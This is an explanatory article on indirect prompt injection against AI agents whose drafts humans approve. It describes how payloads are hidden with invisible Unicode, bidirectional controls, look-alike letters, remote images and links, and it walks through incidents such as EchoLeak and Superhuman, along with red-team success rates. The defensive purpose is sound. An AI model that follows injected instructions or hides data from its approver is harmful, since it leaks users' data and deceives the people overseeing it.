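# Hidden payloads in drafts prepared by AI agents, and what human approval catches

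## How an agent's draft can carry what its approver does not see

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, chooses and operates tools. It can search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or fill in a form. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent uses one tool after another, reading what each returns, until it has a result. Often the result is a *draft*, which is work the agent has prepared but not released, such as an email, a document, a spreadsheet, a code change, an invitation or a form. A person then makes the *commit*, which releases the draft by sending, merging, publishing or submitting it. The *commit gate* is the step between draft and commit, and consists of automatic checks, the view of the draft that a person gets, and that person's decision. The *approver* is whoever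 decides at the gate, usually a human but in some systems another model.

Much of what agents read is *untrusted content*, meaning anything that neither the user nor the system's operator wrote or vouched for. It includes most incoming email and nearly all of the web. *Indirect prompt injection* means instructions that someone has placed in content an agent reads, and that the agent then follows as if its user had given them. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that the attacker controls the prompt itself in a direct injection, but a file, web page, email or tool output in an indirect one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an email with hidden text that instructs the agent summarising it to send out recent internal communications. Such instructions on a public web page can affect every agent that processes the page, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a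 victim.

The *payload* is the part of the draft that serves the attacker, and the *carrier* is the place in the draft that holds it, such as a link, a recipient field or a formula. The payload is distinct from the injected instruction, which is in the email the agent reads.

### Why agents stop at a draft

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection has no such cure because a language model has no separate channels for commands and data. The model receives both as a single run of text and predicts what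 comes next. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text ordering a pass, the request and the order are both part of that run. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to give the user's instructions priority or by marking outside content as data, but neither measure creates a boundary that the software enforces.

David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges induces to use its privileges on their behalf. He forecast that this weakness might never go away entirely. Attack success rates have fallen a good deal since he wrote, but his design advice applies as long as some attacks still work. He tells designers to assume that an attacker who gets an instruction through can do the worst that the agent's tools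 allow, and to limit those tools by means that do not depend on the model's judgement.

One such limit is to take away the agent's ability to carry out an action without approval. An agent that can write an email but not send it cannot, by itself, send the wrong one, and sending an email is one of the least reversible actions in office work. After some 6,000 attempts to break one assistant had failed, the programmer Willison (2026) still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

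Limiting an agent to drafts controls only the effects that wait until someone approves the draft. If the agent can open web pages while drafting, it can leak data through the URL it opens without any approver seeing it. When an effect does wait for approval, the approver holds the privileges the agent would otherwise have had, and someone else may induce the approver to use them.

### One supplier's email, from arrival to reply

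In this invented example, Marta buys timber for a furniture maker. Her supplier, Northfield, emails to ask whether the October delivery can come a week early, with eight of her colleagues copied. Marta asks her agent to answer the question.

Marta alone wrote the request, and it contains nothing malicious. The attack begins when the agent opens Northfield's email, which also contains an instruction meant for any AI system that processes it. A stranger who broke into Northfield's mailbox may have written the instruction, or the supplier's own salesman may have. The difference hardly matters for the agent, since either way it receives the instruction as text in the same sequence as Marta's request.

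Next the agent checks the order sheet, finds that an early delivery is fine, and writes a courteous reply. If it has followed the injected instruction, the payload enters the draft at this step. The reply is hard to suspect because it answers Northfield's question, so the attacker has good reason to let the agent do its job properly while adding the payload.

The gate then shows Marta the draft. She reads it, finds the answer correct, and presses send. The email leaves from her address with her signature on it, so her colleagues and Northfield treat it as hers. An attacker could always have written to those people under his own name, but he lacked Marta's authority and her access to the order sheet. He gained the access through the agent, and her authority when she sent the email.

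### Stored form, displayed form and effect

Marta approved only what she saw, which is one of three things people loosely call "the email". The *stored form* is the bytes of the draft, the *displayed form* is what the approver sees of them, and the *effect* is what happens when someone commits the draft. Mail programs, browsers and spreadsheet programs leave things out when they turn the stored form into the displayed form, because nobody wants to read formatting codes or a link's full address. But the effect depends on the stored form and the settings of the systems that receive it, not on the display.

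To stop a payload Marta needs three things. Her view of the draft has to contain it, she has to notice it there, and she has to know what it will do. Each of these can fail, and so there are three kinds of payload. The same reply could carry any of them:

| Kind of payload | Stored form | Displayed form | Effect of sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not displayed at all | Contract prices from the order sheet, as hidden text below the signature | Blank space | Whoever reads Northfield's mailbox gets the prices |
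| Displayed but overlooked | A ninth address in the copy line, one letter away from a colleague's | All nine addresses, in full | A stranger receives the whole thread |
| Read but not understood | A link that lets anyone who holds it edit the order sheet | The link, with the words "current order sheet" | Outsiders can change the quantities |

The kinds need different remedies. Marta cannot find the hidden prices however carefully she looks, because her screen does not show them. Only a different view or an automatic check can help. The ninth address is on her screen, but she misses it because her attention lapses. With the link, she may read every word, and even click to check that it opens the right sheet, without knowing that the link carries the sheet's sharing setting, so telling her to look harder would not help.

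The kind also depends on the mail program and on who reviews the draft. If the program shortens a long copy line to "and six others", the ninth address is hidden and belongs in the table's top row. A colleague who manages the company's shared files would understand the link at once.

Engineers who build approval gates try to use software to close the gap between what the approver sees and what the draft does. A *canonical form* is a single agreed representation in which two drafts look the same if and only if they have the same effects. In *trusted rendering*, code that the agent cannot influence generates the approval view from the actual action, not from the agent's description of it.

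### What the attacker controls

In the supplier case, the attacker controls one email's text, formatting, attachments and apparent sender. Through that email, the attacker may influence everything the agent produces afterwards, including the draft and any summary of it. An agent that has followed an injected instruction can describe its work as though nothing unusual had happened, so its own account of a draft is no evidence that the draft is clean.

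The attacker does not control Marta's request, which existed before the agent opened his email, or the gate's code, provided that its builders kept the agent from editing it. Anyone checking a draft can therefore rely on both. Marta asked for an answer about a delivery date, which does not call for a new recipient. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH have trained agents to make the same comparison, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026). Their method, PIPETTE, trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves what the user wanted. Ready-made attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average in a standard test. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still got through in up to 10% of 40 scenarios that the team had picked as known weak spots. The agent makes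 this comparison in the same model that reads the attacker's text, whereas a gate can make it outside that model.

### How often agents follow injected instructions

The broadest public evidence comes from a competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan, with help from British and American government institutes and several AI developers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that call tools such as email and calendars, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Participants chose a scenario and wrote text that the agent would come across during its task, for instance in a product review. An attempt counted as a success if a program verified that the agent had carried out a specified harmful action and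 a model judged that the agent's visible answer met conditions such as giving no sign of the injection.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. Of the three settings, tool-using agents like Marta's had the highest rate, at 4.8%, and coding agents had the lowest, at 2.5%. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a partner in the work, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that more capable models were not always more robust. It also notes that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones, while the reverse was rarely true. Hiding which model reads the mail is therefore poor protection.

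These percentages differ from the chance that a given email hijacks a given agent. They are too high in one respect, because participants could see the whole conversation and the organisers asked developers to switch off their extra filters. They are too low in another, because they exclude attempts in which the agent took the harmful action but revealed it in its message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in roughly 16% of attempts, about twice its official rate. A payload enters a draft whether or not the agent's message reveals it, though a message that does gives the approver a chance to catch it.

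Newer models do better. Gray Swan and its partners have since built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked across several models. Anthropic measured a success rate on this benchmark of 0.2% for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5, its model of July 2026, and 2.0% for an attacker with 15 attempts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. If attempts were independent, 3.1% would grow to about 38% after 15 attempts. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors', and it tested the competitors' models through public services that may include further safeguards.

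The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for its sibling Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the safest of the three. In Anthropic's 15-attempt figures, Luna is the worst, at 43.9%. On the shared benchmark, 2.6% of attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Mythos 5 when given 15 attempts. In a browser test with attacks by professional testers, the model failed at least once in 71 of 129 scenarios, but in none with the company's additional safeguards on. Buyers should be just as careful with a vendor's claim to have hardened an agent against thousands of attacks. Help Net Security reports that in three of four comparisons the agent trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack, possibly because most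 of the collection was one trick in different words. The tests were small, with worst results of 19 hijacked tasks out of 40 against 11 in the main comparison.

Anthropic has written that a success rate of 1% is still a meaningful risk. Suppose that Marta's company has agents draft 1,000 replies a day, that one incoming email a day contains a competent injection, and that 3% of those injections succeed. A payload then reaches an approver roughly once a month, among some 30,000 harmless drafts. The important measures of the gate are its *catch rate*, the share of harmful drafts it stops, and its *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless drafts it stops. At one harmful draft a month, the company would need years to learn the catch rate from real attacks, and it would never find out about the payloads that nobody noticed. It can instead run a *seeded test*, in which someone puts a harmless marked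 flaw into real review work and checks whether the approver notices it.

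## Checking text and code for invisible, reordered and look-alike characters

Some characters have no visible shape, so they can hide a message even in plain text. Marta's reply could carry the contract prices below her signature this way, without white lettering or a tiny font. Other characters change the order in which text appears on the screen, and some look exactly like a different letter. An agent can put any of them into an email, a line of code, a file name or the command it asks permission to run.

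Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives each character a number called a *code point*, written with the prefix U+ (the letter A is U+0041). An encoding such as UTF-8 turns each code point into one to four bytes. To display text, a program converts the bytes back to code points, follows any layout instructions among them, and draws a shape from a font for each of the rest. The layout instructions are also characters. One makes two letters join up and another makes the next words run from right to left, and neither has a shape of its own. Unicode calls most such characters "default ignorable" because a program that does not support them should draw nothing.

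Whether a character is invisible depends on the program displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of the 235 code points in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories, in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It counts 130 of them as invisible, with the caveat that some browsers and editors may show a few of these. A check limited to those two categories would still miss variation selectors and blank letters, which are in other Unicode categories.

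### Characters with no visible shape

The *tag characters* are a second copy of the ordinary English keyboard characters, in a part of Unicode that most programs do not display. *Ascii Smuggling*, a page in the manual for the language-model testing tool garak, explains that their main legitimate use is to select a variant of an emoji, such as a flag. For example, the Scottish flag is a black flag followed by five tag letters for the region and a closing tag. A draft does not need tag characters outside such flags.

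They matter for agents because many language models can read them as ordinary letters. In Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a model can also write them. He set up a version of ChatGPT that printed an invisible message between two visible words. Anyone who copied or forwarded the visible words also copied or forwarded the hidden message, and Rehberger pointed out that this undermines human approval.

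*Zero-width characters* occupy no space. The zero width space marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai that don't put spaces between words. The joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), or Standard 55, gives the example of the Persian word for "update", which becomes the man's name Behrooz if its non-joiner is removed. Sinhala needs the joiner to write "Sri Lanka", and many family emoji are several people linked by joiners.

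A single zero-width character can make two strings that look identical compare as different, so a test for a blocked user name can fail. Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* that an attacker can hide any text in sequences of just two different invisible characters, so a filter that covers only the tag characters is not enough.

A *variation selector* specifies a particular form of the character before it, such as a colourful heart instead of a plain one, or a regional form of a Chinese character. Unicode has 256 numbered selectors. Each applies to a single preceding character, so a heart followed by forty selectors instead of one is abnormal. The security company FireTail (2026) warns that a person reviewing logs will see only a harmless emoji while the model receives the hidden text. According to Rehberger, hiding text this way does not seem to require an emoji.

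*Blank glyphs* take up space but are invisible. Two examples are the Hangul filler, which stands in for a missing part of a Korean syllable, and the empty Braille cell. Unicode classes the Hangul filler as a letter, so JavaScript accepts it as a variable name, which looks like a gap in the code. The empty Braille cell is not on Unicode's default-ignorable list, so a gate has to check for it separately.

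### How a length check exposes hidden text

Suppose a subject line has 12 visible English letters followed by 100 tag characters. Marta sees 12 characters, but software that counts code points finds 112. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte and a tag character takes four, so the line occupies 12 + 400 = 412 bytes. JavaScript would report a length of 212, because it counts in 16-bit units and each tag character takes two. The checker can detect the hidden characters from any of these counts without decoding them.

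Looking at the text in another program is less dependable. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* links to a file that appears to contain only a pair of square brackets. A short script listed 12 tag characters between them, and the whole file, including the line ending, is 15 code points and 51 bytes. Some readers who opened it saw the two brackets, and one of them noticed that Safari drew the first slightly larger than the second. Others saw a row of garbled characters because their browser had guessed the wrong encoding.

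Byte counts alone would flag most of the world's languages, since a Persian letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. A better method is to count code points before and after removing default-ignorable characters and blank glyphs. The gate then has to check whether any difference has a legitimate source, such as the Scottish flag emoji, which contains six invisible characters, or a family-of-four emoji, which contains three joiners.

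Rehberger suggests flagging messages with a large number of hidden characters. That works for hidden messages, but a threshold will miss a single zero-width character that makes a comparison fail. In code, the gate should therefore report even one hidden character that has no known legitimate use. Counting characters or bytes won't identify a look-alike. If a Cyrillic letter replaces one letter in a line of 12 English letters, the line still has 12 code points. It grows to 13 bytes in UTF-8, but an accented letter could have the same effect.

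### Code that runs in a different order from the one on screen

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Computers store them in reading order, like English, and use a set of rules called the Bidirectional Algorithm to decide the order on the screen. These rules sometimes give the wrong result when English and Hebrew are mixed, so Unicode provides invisible *bidirectional controls* that start or end a stretch of text with a given direction.

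*Trojan Source*, a 2021 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Boucher and Anderson, showed how these controls can deceive a person who reviews code. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, reads characters in stored order. Most programming languages allow any character inside a comment or a quoted string, so the compiler accepts the controls there and ignores them. The program that displays the code applies them, even past the end of the comment, so they can rearrange real code on the rest of the line. An attacker who places them well gets a line that looks like valid code in both orders, and the reviewer sees a different program from the one the compiler builds.

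They built working examples in 12 languages. In one, a few lines of Python appear to withdraw 50 from an account that holds 100, but the balance stays at 100. The word "return", which ends the function early, looks like part of a comment but runs as code. In another, a test of whether the user is an administrator looks like code but is inside a comment, so the program treats everybody as an administrator. In a third, what looks like a comment after a quoted string is part of the string, so a comparison fails.

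The controls survive copying and pasting. A reviewer might notice that the cursor jumps as it moves along a line, or that the editor colours the code oddly, but Boucher and Anderson doubted that most developers would notice or investigate.

Approval prompts have the same weakness. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which analyses the software around coding agents, notes that an operator who approves a command with administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one on the screen. Attackers had used the controls in file names for years to make a program in an email look like a document.

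Boucher and Anderson began notifying 19 suppliers in July 2021 and published their findings on 1 November, announcing them in *Trojan Source* (2021) on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. Nine suppliers committed to a patch. By the time the full paper appeared in 2023, GitHub displayed a warning banner and showed the control characters as code points. Bitbucket also made them visible, while GitLab and the editor Visual Studio Code marked both control characters and possible look-alikes. Emacs highlighted suspicious uses. Rust's compiler stopped with an error, and GCC gave a warning by default. The LLVM project put a check in a separate tool because it feared slowing down its compiler, and the Java team called the issue a problem for editors. A reviewer's protection therefore depends on the programming language and the tool used to read the code.

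### How strict a check for reordering should be

Boucher and Anderson consider banning text-direction controls in source code sufficient in most settings. A program that must print one can use a visible escape sequence instead. They also propose a milder rule, under which every control that opens a stretch of text must be closed by a matching one within the same comment or string. They argue that this would make it impossible to distort code outside comments and strings.

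The Unicode Consortium disagrees with a ban and gives examples that also slip past the milder rule. In one, a C++ statement appears to report "0 errors" when there are none, but does the opposite. Its only invisible characters are right-to-left marks, which have no closing character. In another, an Ada loop seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last. The stored range actually goes from last to first, so the loop never runs, and the line contains no invisible characters.

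Line endings can mislead in a similar way. If the editor starts a new line at a character that the compiler does not recognise as a line ending, a safety check can appear on its own line even though the compiler treats it as part of the comment above.

Standard 55 therefore relies mainly on how editors display code. An editor should divide each line into the programming language's units, keep them in their true order, and apply the right-to-left rules only within each one. Visual Studio, and Visual Studio Code since version 1.66, do this with a small exception for comments. For terminals and emailed patches, where nobody can rely on such a display, the standard describes a conversion that inserts marks so that the code appears in the right order as plain text. It also recommends a warning whenever a control character's effect crosses from one unit to the next.

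I would still run the simple scan for unclosed directional controls. GitHub ran such a scan for Boucher and Anderson on more than a billion code changes from January to mid-October 2021, and it flagged 7,444. Of these, 98.8% were false positives, often because software had put a directional character in front of a file path. But the scan flagged only about seven in every million harmless changes, so a team can review every alert. A team that writes in Hebrew or Arabic should expect more alerts.

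### Look-alike letters and the skeleton comparison

Latin, Greek and Cyrillic each have a capital A, and in most fonts the three look the same. Boucher and Anderson defined two functions that both appeared to be named sayHello, but one had a Cyrillic letter in place of the H. They got the wrong one to run in 10 of the 12 languages. GNU's C and C++ compilers rejected the code, and Rust's compiled it with a warning. Standard 55 gives a subtler example, a short C program that seems to set every cell of a table to zero. One of its two loop counters is a Cyrillic letter that looks like i, and the program clears only the diagonal.

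A gate can't remove such letters, because Russians need them, and highlighting each one would produce so many warnings that users who write in other alphabets would switch them off. What a checker wants to know is whether a name resembles some other name that matters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), or Standard 39, answers that with a comparison of *skeletons*. Software computes a skeleton for each of two names as follows:

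1. Split accented characters into a letter and an accent.
2. Drop the default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its group of look-alikes, from a table that Unicode publishes.
4. Split accented characters again, since step 3 may have introduced new ones.

If the names differ but their skeletons match, a reader may take one for the other.

C's standard library function isspace tests whether a character is a space. Suppose a code change adds a function named іѕѕрасе, written in seven Cyrillic letters. The table replaces each letter with its Latin look-alike, so both names have the skeleton "isspace" and the gate issues a warning. A check for mixed alphabets would have missed the new name because all its letters are Cyrillic.

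The domain paypaI.com, which someone used to collect passwords in July 2000, has a capital i where the real name has a small L. The table replaces the capital i with a small L and the m with "rn", so paypaI.com and paypal.com both have the skeleton "paypal.corn". Because even the real domain's skeleton differs from its name, skeletons are fit only for comparing. MetaCPAN's documentation for a Perl version warns against displaying, storing or transmitting them.

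Domain names ignore case, so much software converts them to lowercase first. The false name then becomes paypai.com, whose skeleton no longer matches. A gate should compare the name as the approver sees it, before this conversion.

The comparison needs a list of names to protect. For code, the simplest tool compares the names within one file. Rust's compiler compares all names within a package, and a compiler that knows which names are in use at each point can avoid warning about unrelated ones. For domains and addresses, the list has to come from the organisation's own contacts. A misspelt name has a different skeleton from the real one, so this method would miss the ninth address in Marta's copy line if the stranger had dropped a letter from it.

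The table has limits as well. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by the developer paultendo, counts 6,565 characters in it and names coverage as the weak point. Which letters look alike also depends on the font. Another piece by paultendo, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, describes a conflict between the table and NFKC, a common procedure that replaces typographic variants with plain letters. The table treats the old long s as an f, which it resembles, but NFKC turns it into an s. A gate that applies NFKC before comparing can therefore miss the resemblance to f.

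Standard 55 suggests splitting names that use more than one alphabet into words, at capitals and underscores, so that each word can be checked separately. A Russian programmer may well write "HTTP" followed by the Russian for "request", but a Russian word in which one letter is a Latin look-alike deserves a warning.

### A rule for each group

Deleting every invisible character from every draft damages legitimate text. The Scottish flag emoji becomes a plain black flag, and the family emoji splits into separate people. Persian words change spelling and sometimes meaning. Hebrew sentences containing English names or numbers can end up in the wrong order. Standard 55 includes an Arabic sentence which says that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. Without the effect of its directional controls, the sentence appears to say that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

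A gate therefore needs four responses. It can *remove* a character, *escape* it by showing a written-out code such as U+202E in its place, *warn* the approver but leave the text alone, or *allow* it. These rules follow from the uses and abuses above:

| Group | Emails and documents | Code, commands, file names and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Allow in a complete flag emoji; otherwise remove and warn | Escape and warn, except for flags in quoted text |
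| Zero-width characters | Allow in emoji and in languages that need them; otherwise remove | Allow where the spelling of a word requires them; otherwise escape and warn |
| Variation selectors | Allow one after a character that has variants; remove any others and warn about a run | Allow one after an emoji in quoted text; otherwise escape and warn |
| Blank glyphs | Allow in Korean or Braille text; otherwise replace with a space and warn | Escape and warn |
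| Bidirectional controls and marks | Allow in text with right-to-left letters if each control has its partner; otherwise warn | Escape, and warn if the effect leaves the comment or string |
| Look-alike letters | Allow; warn if a name matches a protected one | Warn, and never replace |

Escaping usually belongs in the approval view, not in the draft. Inside a quoted string in code, an escape code can produce the same character when the program runs, but in a file name it would make a different name. In that case, the gate should show the code in the approval view and hold the draft until someone decides. Where a language needs an invisible character, a less prominent mark is enough. Windows Notepad draws a thin bar for the non-joiner, as Standard 55 suggests. The standard also requires the character to keep its effect while the mark is displayed. Otherwise, the sentence about YouTube would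 reverse in the approval view.

Removing invisible characters silently hides a warning sign. A hundred tag characters in Marta's draft suggest that the agent followed somebody else's instructions, or at least copied text from a source that contained some. Either way, she should distrust the rest of the draft, but she won't know to if the gate cleans it without telling her. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned text, raising an alert when they differ, and logging what was removed. It also recommends requiring explicit confirmation before generated code with invisible characters goes out. The order of the cleaning steps matters too, and should be decided as part of the gate's overall design.

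### What assistants do with invisible text

Some vendors remove invisible characters before their models read a text. Public tests from 2025 and 2026 give a patchy picture:

| Date | Test | Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | FireTail, tag characters | Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude |
| January 2026 | FireTail, text behind an emoji | Gemini; Grok at the second attempt | Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude |
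| February 2026 | Rehberger, tag characters in instruction files | GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model | Claude Code |

According to Cyber Security News, FireTail reported the first result to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google answered "no action". BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports Google's reason, which was that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person). The OECD's incident database entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), recorded the refusal on 8 October. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, replied that preventing social engineering does make users safer. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports his advice to consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and calendars until Google fixed the problem.

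Snider has the better argument where an assistant acts as a go-between. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, describes a case in which the victim sees a calendar entry titled "Meeting", while Gemini also reads the hidden characters in it. People can learn to distrust a suspicious message, but only if their screen shows it. Microsoft did treat a related problem as a security flaw, and in 2024 it fixed a version in which hidden characters carried data out of Copilot through a link.

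Rehberger's result is less settled than the table suggests. He had planted invisible instructions in a "skill", a file that tells an agent how to do a type of task. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* (2026), he writes that on 10 February Claude Code consistently detected them and refused, which it had not done a week earlier. He could not tell whether Anthropic had intended the change. The web version, claude.ai, had no such protection for skills when he checked on 9 February.

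All these tests measure whether an assistant reads hidden text. A checker also needs to know whether it writes hidden text into a draft. Cleaning the input does not rule this out, because an agent that can run code can generate any character. Rehberger recommends filtering both what goes into a model and what comes out, with automated tests to confirm that the filters work. Review tools need the same testing. The GitHub banner that Boucher and Anderson describe covers bidirectional controls, so a code change without the banner may still contain tag characters. Language Log's author believes that WordPress removes tag characters from the text it stores, which would clean a blog post but not an email. Vendors have also since replaced many of the models in the table. Marta's company can test its own mail program and approval view by sending a harmless draft with one character from each group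 through both, and repeating the test after each update.

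## Checking links and remote images

Data concealed in a draft with hidden characters reaches only the people who receive the draft, but data in a web address can also reach whoever runs the server at that address. Any program that requests the address sends it to the server, including whatever an agent has written into it.

In the invented address `img.example/offers/logo.png?v=4471`, the part before the first slash is the domain, which determines the server that gets the request. The path, `/offers/logo.png`, and the query, which begins at the question mark, normally specify what the server should return. But the server's owner can return the same picture every time and record the requests. Websites commonly keep such records, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. If Marta's agent replaces 4471 with the contract prices, the owner can find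 them in an ordinary log. The agent could also put the prices at the start of the domain, where 4471 appears in `4471.img.example`, so checking only the path and query isn't enough.

Addresses allow only certain characters, so software often converts other data to base64, which uses 64 characters. Each character represents six bits, because 2⁶ = 64. An address with 2,000 characters of base64 therefore holds 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes. That is enough for about 250 words of English, or 60 lines of Marta's order sheet at 25 characters a line, and a draft can contain several such addresses.

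The loss can be far larger if the leaked data gives access to other data. In May 2026 the security company PromptArmor reported that Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork could retrieve "pre-authenticated download links", which open a file without a login. Such a link fits easily into an image address and gives the attacker the whole file, so limiting the length of addresses does little to reduce the damage.

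### Who requests the address after Marta presses send

A link usually does nothing until someone clicks it. A remote image can be a single pixel. The email contains only the image's address, so the mail program has to request the image to display it.

Suppose Marta's reply includes such an image, with the prices in its address. She sends the reply only to the intended recipients, Northfield and her eight colleagues. As soon as one of the nine opens it in a program that loads remote images, the prices go to the attacker's server. Marta's company can block remote images in her colleagues' mail programs, but it cannot control the settings at Northfield.

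| In the draft | Who sends the request | When | What the server's owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote image in an email | A recipient's mail program, or the mail provider on its behalf | On display, sometimes on delivery | The data, the time, and the network address of the reader or provider |
| Link in an email | A recipient's browser, or a security product that tests links | On a click or a test | The same, and after a click a visitor whom the page can ask for a password |
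| Link in a chat message | Often the chat service | When the message appears | The data and the time |

Slack and Discord fetch pasted links to show a preview with a title and a picture, as Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. PromptArmor found that people who use the agent OpenClaw through Telegram have the same problem by default. A program that posts to Slack can turn previews off for its own messages, and a gate for chat drafts should do so. The approval view must not load remote images either. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a case in which the user's browser had already sent the data when the approval prompt appeared.

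A link's text and its address are stored separately and can differ. The text can even be the full address of another site. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Heinzelmann and Port tested this in 2025 on Shortwave, an email program with an AI assistant. Hidden instructions in a phishing email made the assistant vouch for the email and present links to the testers' site as links to Shortwave's own. Shortwave then added a confirmation box that shows the full address after a user clicks a link. The box helps Shortwave's users, but if Marta sends such a link, her recipients may not have that box, and they have good reason to trust her.

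### Three attacks on email assistants

The best-known demonstrations involve answers that an assistant showed to its own user. None of the three below had a person approve and send a draft.

The first is the 2024 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes. Instructions in one email made the assistant search for other emails, such as those with login codes, and write their contents into a link in invisible characters. The link looked harmless, and the attack worked only if the user clicked it. Microsoft closed Rehberger's first report, which covered only the invisible characters, as low severity within a day. He reported the complete attack in February, and by July it no longer worked. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Copilot appeared to have stopped displaying links.

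EchoLeak, also in Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed no click. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the account of the team that found it. The attacker sent an email and waited until the user asked Copilot about something that made it retrieve that email. Copilot then put the most sensitive information it had into the address of an image in its answer, and the browser requested the image. Three safeguards failed:

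- A classifier, meant to keep injected instructions away from the model, passed the email because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed an alternative notation for links and images in Markdown, the formatting language of the answers.
- A Content Security Policy, which is a list of the domains from which a web page may load material, kept the browser from contacting the attacker directly. But one of the domains on it belonged to Microsoft Teams and had a service that would fetch any outside address on request.

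In 2023, Rehberger told OpenAI and Microsoft about images that leaked data without a click. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, nevertheless reported EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that in earlier attacks either the user had to direct the assistant to the malicious text or the attacker could get only certain data. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, the team told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft completed its fix in May, and the flaw became public in June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

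The third case is from the email program Superhuman. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how a user asked for a summary of recent mail, and an email the user had never opened made the assistant add an image to the summary. Superhuman's policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form's owner can create a web address that fills in the form and submits it. The image had this kind of address, with the user's emails as the form entries, so the browser submitted them to the attacker's form when it tried to load the image. A single answer from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

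Web programmers normally use GET requests for reading data and POST requests for submitting it. Loading an image sends a GET request, so allowing images from a reputable domain looks safe. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identified the root cause as a policy that allowed requests to such a domain, combined with Google Forms storing data from GET requests. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and deployed a first patch a day later.

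A remote image in a draft works the same way, because a mail program requests it just as the browser did. A gate has more time to act than these assistants had, because the image isn't requested until the email reaches a recipient, as long as the approval view loads nothing. But a Content Security Policy covers only its own web page. The policy of Marta's assistant doesn't affect a mail program at Northfield, so the gate must remove the image from the email.

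PromptArmor's report on Copilot Cowork describes the case closest to a sent draft. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks for permission before sending an email. However, it sent messages to the user's own inbox without asking. When the user opened those messages, images in them could leak data.

### How lists of allowed domains fail

A domain name shows who runs a server but not what the server does with a request. The policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, 11 of which allow every subdomain, so Microsoft would have had to know how every service on all of them behaved.

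A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis reported another attack on Copilot that relied on an allowed domain, this time Bing's. Bing's image search would fetch an outside address, as the Teams service had done, and the domain was already on the list in Ravia's report. The browser also requested the image before the filter had finished cleaning the answer, so a gate has to finish cleaning an answer before it displays any of it.

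Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, has collected further cases, and together they show several ways in which an allowed domain can be unsafe:

| What was wrong with the allowed domain | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| It fetched outside addresses on request | Microsoft 365 Copilot, through Teams and later Bing |
| It stored data from an image request | Superhuman, through Google Forms |
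| It accepted uploads to an attacker's account | Claude Cowork, through Anthropic's own programming interface |
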